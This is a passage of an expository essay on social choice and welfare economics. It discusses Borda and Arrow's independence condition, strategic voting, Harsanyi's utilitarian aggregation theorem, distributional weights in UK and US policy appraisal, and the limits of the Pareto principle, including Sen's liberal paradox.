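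A practical reason to require independence is that it prevents a losing candidate from determining who wins. *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* (Maskin, 2024) gives a made-up example with candidates from the 2016 Republican primaries. In it, 40% of voters rank Trump first, then Kasich, then Rubio; 25% rank Rubio first, then Kasich, then Trump; and 35% rank Kasich first, then Trump, then Rubio. If the candidate with the most first choices wins, Trump wins with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Kasich first, Kasich would have won. Under independence, the ranking of Kasich and Trump could not depend on where those voters placed Rubio.

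Arrow also argued that we cannot observe people's preferences about unavailable options. This is a reason for ignoring how voters in the 2000 American presidential election would have ranked Abraham Lincoln, but the condition also excludes their views of Ralph Nader from the comparison between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that Nader was on the ballot, so he was not irrelevant in any ordinary sense, and voters' preferences about him were as observable as any others.

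Independence also excludes information about fairness. In Marc Fleurbaey's example, one person has ten apples and two oranges, and another has three apples and eleven oranges. When deciding whether to move some fruit from one to the other, we might think the present division better if neither person would rather have the other's basket. To know that, we need to know how each of them ranks the present division against one with the baskets swapped. But the swap is a third option, so independence forbids using preferences about it.

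Maskin's main objection is that independence prevents a rule from taking any account of how strongly people feel. He proposes a weaker version, in which the collective ranking of X and Y may also depend on how many options each person places between them. If we know only someone's ranking, and had no prior reason to expect one option to matter more to them than another, the gap in value between X and Y will be larger on average when a third option, Z, lies between them. For instance, if the value of each of three options is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the expected gap is a quarter between neighbours and a half between first and last.

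In the five-person example this inference is correct. The two people who place D between B and A rate B 7 points above A, while the three who place nothing between A and B rate A only 3 points above B. But the inference relies on an average tendency, which can be badly wrong about a particular group. If all five rated their options 10, 2, 1 and 0 from best to worst, the three would prefer A to B by 8 points and the two would prefer B to A by only 2. The Borda rule would still pick B, because the rankings would be the same.

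Maskin proves that the Borda rule is the only voting rule that meets this modified condition together with universal domain, anonymity, neutrality, positive responsiveness and two technical conditions. The first is continuity, and the second is that if separate groups all reach the same ranking without ties, the top option in that ranking also wins when the groups vote together. Weak Pareto and non-dictatorship follow from these conditions.

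The result implies a comparison between people that none of the conditions mentions. Under the Borda rule, one person who ranks X two places above Y exactly cancels two people who rank Y one place above X. The argument about average gaps shows that a two-place gap probably reflects a stronger preference than a one-place gap, but not that the preference is twice as strong, or that a place means the same for everyone. Maskin acknowledges that this weighting results from imposing the conditions together.

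Maskin's proof assumes a continuum of infinitely many voters. Barokas and Nitzan (2025), in *Borda rule and arrow's independence condition in finite societies*, extend the result to finite electorates by also requiring that small changes in preferences not have too much effect. Gendler (2024), in *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda*, needs fewer conditions if there are at least four options. With finitely many voters, universal domain, anonymity, neutrality and the modified condition then leave only the Borda rule, its reverse and a rule that always declares a tie, and weak Pareto eliminates the last two. With exactly three options, other rules remain possible, as Gendler (2024) shows in *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions*.

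Maskin also argues that the modified condition is strong enough to prevent spoilers. He treats an absent candidate as one whom everyone ranks last, and defines a spoiler as a candidate who changes the winner when some voters move that candidate from last place to first. By this definition D is not a spoiler, because nobody ranks it first. But A still loses when D enters, and B's supporters would have good reason to nominate D.

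*Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) weakens independence in a different way and combines the weaker version with five widely accepted conditions. Only one method, Split Cycle, meets them all. It starts from one-to-one majority votes and disregards the narrowest win in each cycle. The five-person example has no cycle, so Split Cycle picks A, as Condorcet would have done. The disagreement between Condorcet and Borda is now about which information from the rest of the ballot should count.

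### Voting strategically

Rules that use the rest of the ballot also give voters a reason to misreport it. When someone raised this problem with Borda, he is said to have replied that his scheme was for honest people. In the five-person example, the Borda rule picks B by 10 points to A's 9. If one of A's three supporters moves B from second place to last, B drops to 8 points and A wins, as that voter wanted. The two people who prefer C could respond by both putting B first, which would bring B back to 10. The winner then depends on how well voters guess one another's plans.

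Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that this problem affects nearly every rule that picks a single winner from people's rankings. If at least three options can win, people may have any preferences, and chance plays no part, then either one person dictates the result or a voter can gain by misreporting in some profile. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives this from a more general theorem that also covers other kinds of ballots, so replacing rankings with grades does not avoid the problem. *Barriers to manipulation in voting* uses "manipulation" as a technical term for misreporting one's preferences, without implying that it is always wrong.

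The exceptions resemble the ways around Arrow's theorem. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. Single-peaked preferences can also remove the incentive to vote insincerely. Suppose each bear names a temperature, the median temperature wins, and Baby's is the median. Papa, who wants hotter porridge than Baby, changes nothing by asking for an even higher temperature. He can move the median only by asking for a lower temperature than Baby, which would make the porridge colder.

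We can also remove the incentive to lie by holding a lottery in which each of the five people has the same chance of being drawn, and following the ranking of whoever is drawn. A then wins with probability 60% and C with probability 40%. B never wins, although it has the largest sum, 35. The expected sum under the lottery is 26.

The theorem proves that opportunities for strategic voting exist, but not how common they are or whether voters know enough to use them. A committee of five who know each other's views may find such opportunities easily, but a single voter can rarely change the result of a large election.

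### Too little information

Arrow proved that no single rule meets all five conditions in every profile. Many rules still meet four of them, and in many profiles majority voting produces a ranking without cycles, as in the five-person example, where the majority ranks the options A, B, D, C. The political scientist William Riker's conclusion that populist democracy, understood as government by the will of the people, is impossible therefore does not follow from the theorem. Nor does the conclusion, which others have drawn, that collective choices are always arbitrary.

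Riker's better point was that different reasonable rules can pick different winners from the same preferences. The majority picks A and the Borda rule picks B, so neither result can be called simply what the five people want. But the choice between the rules is arbitrary only if there is no good reason to prefer one to the other, and Arrow's theorem does not show that. People choosing a rule can use the theorem to see which conditions they cannot have together. Sen (2014) holds that the theorem and the research that followed have greatly strengthened our ability to think rationally about collective decisions.

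Sen traces the impossibility to how little information Arrow allowed a rule to use. In 1970 Sen replaced the rankings in Arrow's framework with utility numbers and found that cardinal utilities alone do not remove the impossibility, because we can still stretch each person's scale separately. If we can also compare utilities between people, rules such as adding them up meet all five conditions, suitably restated. For example, B's total exceeds A's whether or not D is available, so D does not affect how the rule ranks A and B.

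Another way to use more information is to have voters grade each option, for example as "good", "acceptable" or "poor". A rule that ranks options by their median grade also meets restated versions of Arrow's conditions when the number of voters is odd. If we treat the five people's ratings as grades, the medians are 10 for A, 7 for B, 6 for D and 0 for C, so A wins. Removing D does not change the other medians, as long as people do not adjust their grades to the options on offer.

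Using grades to avoid Arrow's theorem depends on people using them in similar ways. The philosopher Michael Morreau showed that if their standards for awarding a grade can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's theorem applies. Arrow came to see grading as a real alternative. In a 2012 interview, he described voters who call candidates good or bad instead of only ranking them, and said this "changes the nature of voting".

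## What value judgments does a weighted average make?

If utilities are comparable, we can add up what different people gain and lose, but it doesn't follow that we should. Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects on everyone, but he never tried to justify summing in particular, as Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi offered a justification that begins with how people choose between lotteries.

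A person who obeys expected utility theory values a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that such utilities exist for anyone whose preferences between lotteries are consistent in a few specified ways. Those preferences determine the person's utility scale except for its zero and its unit. In the five-person example, if each of the two minority members is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of C and a 30% chance of A, then B has a utility of 7 for each of them on a scale where A is 0 and C is 10.

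### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi assumed that individuals' preferences satisfy expected utility theory, and that society's preferences, meaning those of someone judging from a moral point of view, do too. He also assumed that if every individual is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society (Pareto indifference). Together, these assumptions imply that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, W = β₁U₁ + β₂U₂ + … + βₙUₙ, plus a constant that does not affect the ranking.

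We can see why by treating the ratings in the five-person example as utilities of this kind. A lottery with a 50% chance of B, a 25% chance of A and a 25% chance of C gives each of the five people an expected utility of 6 (3.5 from B and 2.5 from A and C together), the same as D's utility. Since all five are indifferent between D and the lottery, society must be indifferent too. Since society obeys expected utility theory, D's social utility must be half of B's plus a quarter of A's and a quarter of C's. If society values A at 30, B at 35 and C at 20, as the plain sum does, it must value D at 30.

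The general proof extends this reasoning to all lotteries. Pareto indifference means that social utility can depend only on the individuals' utilities. If each person's utility from one lottery is halfway between their utilities from two others, expected utility theory requires the social utility of that lottery to be halfway between the social utilities of the other two. The same holds for any other proportion. Only a weighted sum, plus possibly a constant, has this property. A formula that squares somebody's utility or multiplies two people's utilities together does not.

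Pareto indifference alone allows a person's weight to be zero or negative, and a negative weight would make society count that person's gain as a loss. D'Aspremont and Mongin (2008), in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, explain that the strong Pareto principle rules this out by making all the weights positive. The weights are unique, apart from multiplying them all by the same number, if for each person there is a pair of lotteries between which everyone else is indifferent but that person is not. The five-person example does not meet this condition, because three of the people have identical ratings. Weights of 3, 0 and 0 for those three people produce the same totals as weights of 1 each.

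Harsanyi's premises do not determine how large the weights should be. If each of the three has a weight of 1 and each of the two has a weight of w, the totals are 30 for A, 21 + 14w for B, 20w for C and 18 + 12w for D. A wins if w is below 9/14, B wins if it is between 9/14 and 3.5, and C wins if it is above 3.5. A society can satisfy every premise of the theorem while giving the two people half the weight of the others or four times as much.

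### Why equal weights are hard to define

Whether setting w at 1 is fair depends on the units of utility. Raising w to 4 gives the same totals as keeping w at 1 and multiplying the two people's ratings by four, as we did in the first section. The two people would make the same choices in either case, even between lotteries, so we cannot tell from their choices whether we have given them extra weight or only written their utilities in smaller units.

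D'Aspremont and Mongin show that adding anonymity yields equal weights. Anonymity here requires society to be indifferent when people swap utility numbers, but anyone who accepts that requirement has already decided that equal numbers stand for equal amounts. Greaves agrees that without an interpersonal comparison, Harsanyi's theorem supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

Harsanyi thought that people compare the utility of different people all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines having a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wondering which friend would enjoy it most. People differ in what they enjoy because of their genes, education and experience, so in principle a single psychological law could give anyone's utility from their circumstances and personal characteristics. We know this law only roughly and will make mistakes, especially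 about people from other cultures, but Harsanyi argued that a judgment can be mistaken without being meaningless. He admitted that some cases may be hopeless, such as judging whether admirers of a very esoteric form of abstract art really enjoy it as much as they claim.

But nobody could work out the proposed law from choices alone without first assuming how the units compare. In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng instead uses a unit based on experience, the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. The idea goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth. On this measure, someone who can distinguish 40 steps between misery and bliss has twice the range of someone who can distinguish 20. We would still have to decide whether finer perception should give a person's happiness more weight.

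### Putting everyone on a scale from 0 to 1

Another approach is to treat everyone's range as equal. Each person's worst option gets 0, their best gets 1, and the others fall in between according to that person's utilities, so nobody can gain influence by claiming to feel strongly about everything. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, call the sum of these scores relative utilitarianism and list several derivations of such a formula, including one by Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens from 1999.

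With only two options, however, the rule is majority voting, since everyone gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other. *Individual and Social Welfare* (Pearce, 2021) gives an example of how this can ignore the size of each person's stake. Four kindergarten children would each get 1,001 toys under one option and 1,000 under the other. A fifth child has a fatal illness and will get treatment only if the other four get 1,000. After rescaling, the extra toys win by 4 to 1, because one more toy and a child's life each count for a full point.

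Rescaling also makes the result depend on which options are available. Suppose three people rate X at 1 and Y at 0, and two people do the reverse, so X wins 3 to 2. Now suppose there is a third option, E, which the three rate at −1 and the two rate at 0.5.

| Option | Each of the three | The same, rescaled | Each of the two | Sum | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
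| Y | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| E | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | −2 | 1 |

E comes last with or without rescaling, but rescaling makes Y win. The three people's range now runs down to E, so their preference for X over Y counts for half a point instead of a whole one. Y's supporters could win by nominating anything that the other side dislikes enough. Removing an option can also change the result. If we take C out of the original five-person example and rescale, A beats B by 3 to 2.75, although B's sum was larger than A's before and C's was the smallest.

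We could prevent this by measuring everyone's range over all conceivable options, not just the available ones. But someone would have to decide what counts as conceivable. People for whom the worst conceivable outcome is especially terrible would also have less say in ordinary decisions, because each ordinary gain would be a smaller fraction of their range.

### Adding, multiplying and helping the worst off

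People who accept some comparisons between individuals' utilities still have to decide how to combine those utilities. Suppose Ann and Bob have the following utilities for three options, on a scale that means the same for both.

| Option | Ann | Bob | Sum | Product | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 2 |
| Q | 7 | 4 | 11 | 28 | 4 |
| R | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

P has the highest sum. Adding utilities treats a one-point gain as equally valuable whoever receives it, so the 3 points Ann gains from P over Q outweigh the 2 Bob loses. The utilities need a common unit but not a common zero, because adding 10 to all of Bob's utilities would raise every sum by 10 and P would still win.

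Maximin ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is, and it picks R. Applying it requires comparing people's levels of utility, such as whether Bob under Q is worse off than Ann under R, but not measuring the difference. Harsanyi notes that someone who recognises only ordinal preferences can consistently compare people's levels, but cannot compare their gains without accepting cardinal utility. People who reject sums can therefore still use maximin. The philosopher John Rawls made the rule famous, though he later identified the worst off by their share of "primary goods", such as income and opportunities, instead of by their utility.

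Maximin puts no limit on how much others may have to give up to help the worst-off person. It ranks R above an option that gives Ann 1,000 and Bob 4.9. It ranks R equal to an option that gives Ann 9 and Bob 5, so it violates the strong Pareto principle, though it satisfies the weak one.

Q has the largest product of utilities. Choosing the option with the largest product is a rule from John Nash's theory of bargaining, and it measures each person's gain or loss as a proportion of what they already have. Moving from P to Q doubles Bob's utility and lowers Ann's by 30%, so the product rises. Moving from Q to R raises Bob's by only 25% and lowers Ann's by 29%, so the product falls. The rule doesn't require a common unit, because multiplying all of Bob's utilities by ten would multiply all three products by ten and leave their order unchanged. But it needs a meaningful zero for each person. If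 we added 10 to each of Bob's utilities, the products would be 120, 98 and 75, and P would win. Nash set each person's zero at what they would get if the bargaining failed, so people's fallback positions affect what counts as a good agreement.

Another family of rules applies a concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, to each utility before adding them up. Prioritarians favour such rules because they hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. With square roots, the totals are 4.58 for P, 4.65 for Q and 4.47 for R, so Q wins. Adding logarithms always gives the same ranking as multiplying the utilities. The function −1/u², where u is the utility, bends more sharply and makes R the winner. As the function bends even more sharply, the rule gets closer to maximin. Choosing how sharply it should bend is a judgment about how much priority the worse off deserve.

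| Rule | Information needed beyond people's rankings | What it values |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Who is better off than whom | Raising the lowest level |
| Product | Cardinal utilities and a zero for each person | Equal percentage gains equally |
| Sum | Cardinal utilities in a common unit | Equal gains equally |
| Sum of concave functions | Cardinal utilities with a common unit and zero | Gains to the worse off more |

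In the five-person example, all of these rules pick B as long as the ratings are comparable, because A and C each get a 0 from someone. The product of the ratings is 16,807 for B, 7,776 for D, and 0 for A and C.

Giving priority to the worse off conflicts with Harsanyi's premises, at least if his utilities measure how well off people are. Suppose Ann is indifferent between a utility of 5 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10, and the choice affects no one else. By Pareto indifference, society must be indifferent too. But a society that gave priority to the worse off by taking the square root of each person's final utility would prefer the certain 5, because the square root of 5 is 2.24, while the average of the square roots of 0 and 10 is 1.58. It could avoid the conflict by taking the square root of each person's expected utility instead, but then it would no longer obey expected utility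 theory.

### Not knowing who you will be

Harsanyi had a second argument for adding, which he first sketched in 1953. He described an impartial judge of how society should divide income as someone who does not know which position in society will be theirs. If this observer thinks they are equally likely to be any of the people affected, and obeys expected utility theory, they will want the highest average utility. An observer with an even chance of being Ann or Bob expects 6 from P, 5.5 from Q and 5 from R, and so chooses P. Rawls used a similar thought experiment, the "veil of ignorance", but rejected the use of probabilities behind it and argued that people would choose by maximin, which would lead them to R.

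Mongin and Pivato describe several difficulties with the observer. Not knowing who you will be may not justify assuming that you are equally likely to be anyone. If observers can assign different probabilities, they will weight people differently, and we need a reason to follow one observer over another. The observer also has to imagine having other people's preferences, not just their incomes. Alice can perhaps adopt some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's outlook, but probably not all of it. If Alice did set aside all her own preferences, it would be unclear who was making the judgment.

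We could drop the appeal to ignorance and give everyone the same weight simply because people matter equally. Mongin and Pivato think this would defeat the purpose of the argument, which was to derive the rule from the observer's ignorance with as few direct ethical assumptions as possible.

### Do choices between lotteries measure well-being?

Sen, and later the economist John Weymark, objected that the utilities in Harsanyi's theorem may not measure well-being. Suppose B would give each of the five people a level of well-being exactly halfway between those of their worst and best options. Because they dislike risk, they would give up B only for a lottery with at least a 70% chance of their favourite option and otherwise their least favourite. Their utility for B is therefore 7, but their well-being under B is 5. A produces 30 points of well-being and B produces 25, so a utilitarian who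 wants the most well-being should choose A, but Harsanyi's sum favours B by 35 to 30.

In this case, Harsanyi's utilities are a concave function of well-being. A prioritarian could accept all his premises and regard the result as giving priority to the worse off. Rawls and Arrow made the related objection that these utilities only express people's attitudes to gambling, which have no moral significance.

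Harsanyi never accepted the distinction. Since Sen was willing to consider ranking policies by a sum of these utilities, Harsanyi saw no point in refusing to call them welfare, and described the refusal as an "elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen thought we can judge how large one gain in welfare is compared with another without inferring this from anyone's choices. In an imagined dialogue between the two sides, the speaker representing Sen says such numbers come from introspection.

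Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that the dispute is about the meaning of "well-being". Before decision theory, according to Greaves, the word did not refer to any one precise quantity. People could rank lives as better or worse, but there were several ways to put numbers on the gaps between them. Harsanyi chose one of them, so he did not confuse his utilities with some other quantity that everyone already understood.

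Greaves may be right about the word, but renaming the numbers does not settle whether the five people should choose A or B. If their decision involves no lottery, they still need a reason to let their caution about lotteries count in favour of B. People who believe that gaps in well-being can be judged directly will see no such reason, while those who think that only lotteries can give the gaps a size have no other measure to use.

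### The value of a fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond criticized Harsanyi's assumption that society should obey expected utility theory. *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (Epstein and Segal, 1992) describes his example. A government has one indivisible good to give to Ann or Bob, who are identical, and it is indifferent about which of them gets it. It can give the good to Ann outright or toss a coin. Under expected utility theory, the two policies are equally good, because the average of two equally good outcomes cannot be better than either. Yet many people think the coin toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance.

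Courts have taken this view of lotteries too. When a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. At his trial, Judge Baldwin held that drawing lots would have been the fair way to choose the victims. Baldwin also thought a lottery guards against partiality, which is a good reason to use one even if fair chances have no value in themselves.

Harsanyi replied that the coin toss does not make the result any more equal. As Segal summarises the point in *Randomization and Fairness*, one person still ends up with the good and the other with nothing. Harsanyi also asked why a lottery run by bureaucrats should be any fairer than the natural lottery that has already taken place through the accidents of birth and life. If artificial lotteries made things fairer, we might have reason to redistribute people's genes at random, which hardly anyone would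 want.

Another challenge is that the argument for tossing the coin seems to apply again after every toss. If fairness is a reason to toss a coin when Ann is about to receive the good, it seems to be a reason to toss again when she is about to receive it after winning the first toss. Epstein and Segal answer that Ann and Bob had equal claims before the toss but not after it. They say something similar about nature's lottery. Their principle favours a coin toss only if society is indifferent between the two outcomes after accounting for any fair chances people have already had.

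A society that reasons this way has to keep track of what might have happened. In an example from Epstein and Segal, two people must share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money. The health is worth 10 points to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2 points, and two units are worth 3. Society maximizes the product of their expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so each expects 7 points and the product is 49.

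After the toss, the winner has 12 points and the loser has 2, a product of 24. If society started afresh, it would give all the money to the loser, because that raises the product to 10 × 3 = 30. It will keep to its plan only if it still averages each person's utility over both ways the coin could have landed. The original plan then scores 7 × 7 = 49, and switching all the money to the loser scores 6 × 7.5 = 45.

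Harsanyi's society avoids this problem because it ignores chances that people had and lost, but this also means it cannot value a fair procedure apart from its results. Epstein and Segal keep the strong Pareto principle and Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals, but replace expected utility theory for society with weaker conditions and a preference for tossing a coin in cases like Diamond's. Their formula includes squares and products of people's utilities, so it is no longer a weighted average.

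### Weights in public policy

Governments often compare policies by adding up costs and benefits in money. An extra £1,000 usually makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one, so equal amounts of money do not represent equal gains in well-being. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising public spending, allows analysts to correct for this by multiplying each group's gains and losses by a distributional weight:

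weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

The incomes are household incomes adjusted for the number of adults and children. A group with half the national median income has a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.46, and a group with twice the median has a weight of about 0.41. Suppose a policy costs the richer group £2,000 and gives the poorer group £1,000. The net result is a loss of £1,000 without weights, but a gain of about £1,650 with them. Analysts who use weights must present both figures, and decision makers may consider other factors.

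The exponent is an estimate of how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. With an exponent of 1, a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, while with 1.3 it is worth more to the poor. The Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* uses 1.0 for essentially the same quantity when setting the weight on benefits to future people, although it also lists published estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent review for the Treasury, recommends 1.25 for both purposes and gives a plausible range of 1 to 1.5. Over that range, an extra pound for a household on half the median income is worth as much as 4 to 8 pounds for a household on twice the median.

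It is unclear what kind of evidence could narrow the range, because sources interpret the exponent differently. HM Treasury describes it as an estimate of how the utility of extra income changes as income rises, which is a matter of fact if we can compare utilities between people. Freeman and Groom describe it as a measure of aversion to inequality. On that interpretation, a higher exponent might also reflect the view that gains to the poor deserve priority, and evidence about how much people benefit from money cannot settle whether they do.

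*Distribution Incidence Research* (Batley, 2026), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, finds that official analysts worldwide rarely use distributional weights and that transport analysts do not use them at all. Batley finds the case for weighting persuasive but sees serious practical obstacles. One is that the people who first receive a benefit may not keep it. If a faster train service raises rents near its stations, some of the passengers' gain goes to landlords, and a weight based on passengers' incomes would be wrong for that part. Another is that few British transport models divide travellers by income.

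The United States tried distributional weights only briefly. In November 2023 the Office of Management and Budget revised Circular A-4, its guidance on analysing the effects of regulations. The revision, which applied to newly proposed rules from March 2024, included optional weights based on how the utility of extra income varies (Fraas, Graham and colleagues, *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation*, 2025). The first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules, also appeared in 2024, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective* (2025).

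The Trump administration rescinded the revised circular in early 2025. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026), who peer-reviewed the revision, still sees a case for updating the guidance, with some caveats.

Agencies that add up unweighted dollars still judge whose well-being counts for more. If the British exponent of 1.3 is right, an extra dollar adds about six times as much well-being to a household on half the median income as to one on twice the median. Counting their dollars equally therefore gives a unit of the richer household's well-being about six times the weight of a unit of the poorer household's.

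## Is Pareto optimality a neutral standard?

Pareto optimality seems to avoid judgments about whose well-being counts for more, because it never sets one person's gain against another's loss. It uses only people's rankings, so in the five-person example we can reject D in favour of B, which all five people prefer, without asking whether a rating of 7 means the same to everyone. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang, 2000) quotes Sen, a leading critic of the Pareto principle, as conceding that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer.

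### How little it decides

The Pareto principle avoids comparisons between people by ranking options only where nobody disagrees. Suppose each of n people is equally likely to prefer either of two options, independently of the others. The probability that they all prefer a given one of the two is 1 in 2^n, which is 1 in 32 for five people and about one in a million for 20. Real people agree more often than this, but a large group can rarely find a proposal that no member opposes.

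The principle narrows the choice even less when people are dividing something they all want. If Ann, Bob and Cem each care only about their own share of 90 dollars, all 4,186 ways to divide the full amount in whole dollars are Pareto optimal, including the one that gives Ann everything. The principle rules out only divisions that leave some of the money undistributed.

Pareto optimality leaves open how much weight each person's preferences get, as a geometric argument shows. Suppose Ann and Bob can choose any lottery between the available options, and we plot Ann's expected utility against Bob's. The possible results form a convex shape, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A Pareto optimal result lies on the upper right edge, where we can draw a straight line that touches the shape without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives a pair of weights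 under which this result has the highest weighted sum. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) proves a version of this for plans that unfold over time. Conversely, any result with the highest weighted sum is Pareto optimal if both weights are positive.

Allowing lotteries can change which options are Pareto optimal. If three options give Ann and Bob utilities of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the third is Pareto optimal, but no weights give it the highest weighted sum. If Ann and Bob can also toss a coin between the first two, the toss gives each of them an expected utility of 5, so the third option is no longer Pareto optimal.

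In the five-person example, A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, and each has the highest weighted sum under some set of weights. People who want a Pareto optimal result still have to decide how much weight to give each person's interests, even if they hoped to avoid that decision.

### Vetoes and the status quo

An option can be Pareto optimal without being a Pareto improvement on what people have now. A change is a Pareto improvement only if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. A is Pareto optimal, but if the five people currently have D, moving to A would not be a Pareto improvement, because the two minority members would drop from 6 to 0.

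Requiring every change to be a Pareto improvement gives each person a veto, so the result depends on where the group starts. If the five people start at D, they can move only to B. If they start at A, B or C, they must stay there, even though C has the smallest sum and loses every one-to-one majority vote.

This is the advantage for the status quo that May's neutrality condition excludes. It has some merit, since a veto would have protected Ann, Bob and Cem from the series of votes that left all three poorer. But a veto also protects whatever people already have, however they got it. Freeing slaves is not a Pareto improvement if it leaves slaveholders worse off. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate slaveholders and paid nothing to the people they had enslaved. Compensation can remove the slaveholders' objection,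 but only by treating what they held before abolition as the baseline.

In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that gives nobody a veto. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers in full and still be better off, whether or not they actually pay. Governments roughly apply this test when they add up unweighted costs and benefits in money.

Suppose a policy gives a richer group £2,000 and costs a poorer group £1,000. It passes the compensation test because the richer group could repay the poorer group and still be £1,000 better off, although the British distributional weights would count the policy as a loss. If the richer group does pay, the policy and payment together are an ordinary Pareto improvement, so we don't need a separate test. If it doesn't, the poorer group is still £1,000 worse off, and it is hard to see why a payment that nobody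 made should count in the policy's favour. Hicks hoped that nearly everyone would come out ahead over a long series of such decisions. That may be true if different people gain each time, but not if the same people keep losing.

The test can also give contradictory results, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose Ann and Bob can plant a field in two ways. Plan X gives Ann two sacks of grain and Bob one sack of beans. Plan Y gives Ann one sack of grain and Bob two sacks of beans. Both would rather have one sack of each than two sacks of the same crop.

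A switch from X to Y passes the test. Bob gains a sack of beans, and if he gave Ann nearly all of it, she would have a sack of grain and almost a sack of beans, which she prefers to her two sacks of grain. Bob would still have slightly more than before. But a switch back from Y to X also passes, because Ann would gain a sack of grain and could give Bob nearly all of it. Scitovsky proposed approving a change only if it passes and the reverse change fails. Under this rule, neither plan beats the other. The economist William Gorman later showed that even this double test can produce a cycle among more than two options, with each option beating the next and the last beating the first.

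### Two readers and one book

So far the Pareto principle has seemed too weak to decide much. In 1970 Sen argued that it is also too strong, because it can conflict with even minimal personal freedom. He imagined a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two people, whom we can call Prude and Lewd.

| | Prude | Lewd |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | nobody reads it | Prude reads it |
| Second choice | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
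| Third choice | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

Prude would hate to read the book, but would hate even more for Lewd to enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would enjoy Prude's discomfort at reading it more. If people may decide for themselves what they read, society should rank "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it", because Lewd wants to read it, and "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", because Prude does not. But both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so the weak Pareto principle requires society to rank them in that order too, which makes the ranking circular.

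Sen proved that the conflict is general. If a rule covers every preference profile, satisfies weak Pareto, and gives at least two people the final say over at least one pair of options each, it will produce a cycle in some profiles. Measuring utilities helps with Arrow's theorem but not here, because a person's final say holds however strongly others feel. Sen concluded that we should sometimes set aside a unanimous preference when it rests on people's wishes about each other's private lives.

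Gibbard replied in 1974 that people can waive their rights. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and a liberal has no obvious reason to stop two consenting adults from making this bargain. Chang defends this reply against several objections from Sen. Sen objects that the bargain would be hard to enforce, since Lewd cannot check that Prude is really reading. Chang answers that a bargain can be hard to carry out and still be desirable. Sen also objects that in Gibbard's system the right always gives way and the Pareto principle never does. Chang replies that each person's wishes about what the other reads override only that person's wishes about their own reading, and that each person has chosen this order of priority.

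Another objection is that Prude or Lewd may believe in minding their own business and so refuse to trade. Chang takes the refusal to show that they do not both prefer the bargain, all things considered, so the Pareto principle no longer recommends it. Sen distinguishes what people choose from what would make them happier, and thinks both could still be happier with the outcome they refused. If so, the dispute is partly about whether the Pareto principle applies to people's choices or their happiness.

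Gibbard's reply works best when Prude and Lewd actually make the bargain. An official who knew their preferences and forced the book on Prude would produce the same outcome and satisfy the Pareto principle, but Prude would not have waived any right. The principle depends only on whether both prefer the outcome, not on whether they agreed to it.

Others doubt that Sen described rights correctly. Pattanaik and Xu (2006), in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics*, explain that Sen treats a right as a limit on which outcomes society may choose, given what the holder prefers. They suggest that giving each person the final say over every pair of outcomes that differ only in that person's private affairs would fit Sen's idea.

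This stronger version can be impossible to satisfy, even when two people are only choosing shirts. Suppose Ann and Bob can each wear white or blue, and Ann wants their shirts to match while Bob wants them to differ. If the shirts differ, Ann would prefer to have worn the other colour, so her right rules out that outcome. If they match, Bob's right rules it out in the same way. Every outcome therefore violates someone's right, even though each person chose a shirt without interference.

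Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura (1992) propose describing rights with a game form instead. A game form lists the actions open to each person and the outcome that each combination of actions produces, without mentioning anyone's preferences. Ann has the right to put on either shirt, and she exercises it by choosing one, whatever Bob wears. This approach also suits rights such as the right not to be arrested without a warrant, which restricts what the police may do whether or not the holder prefers the result.

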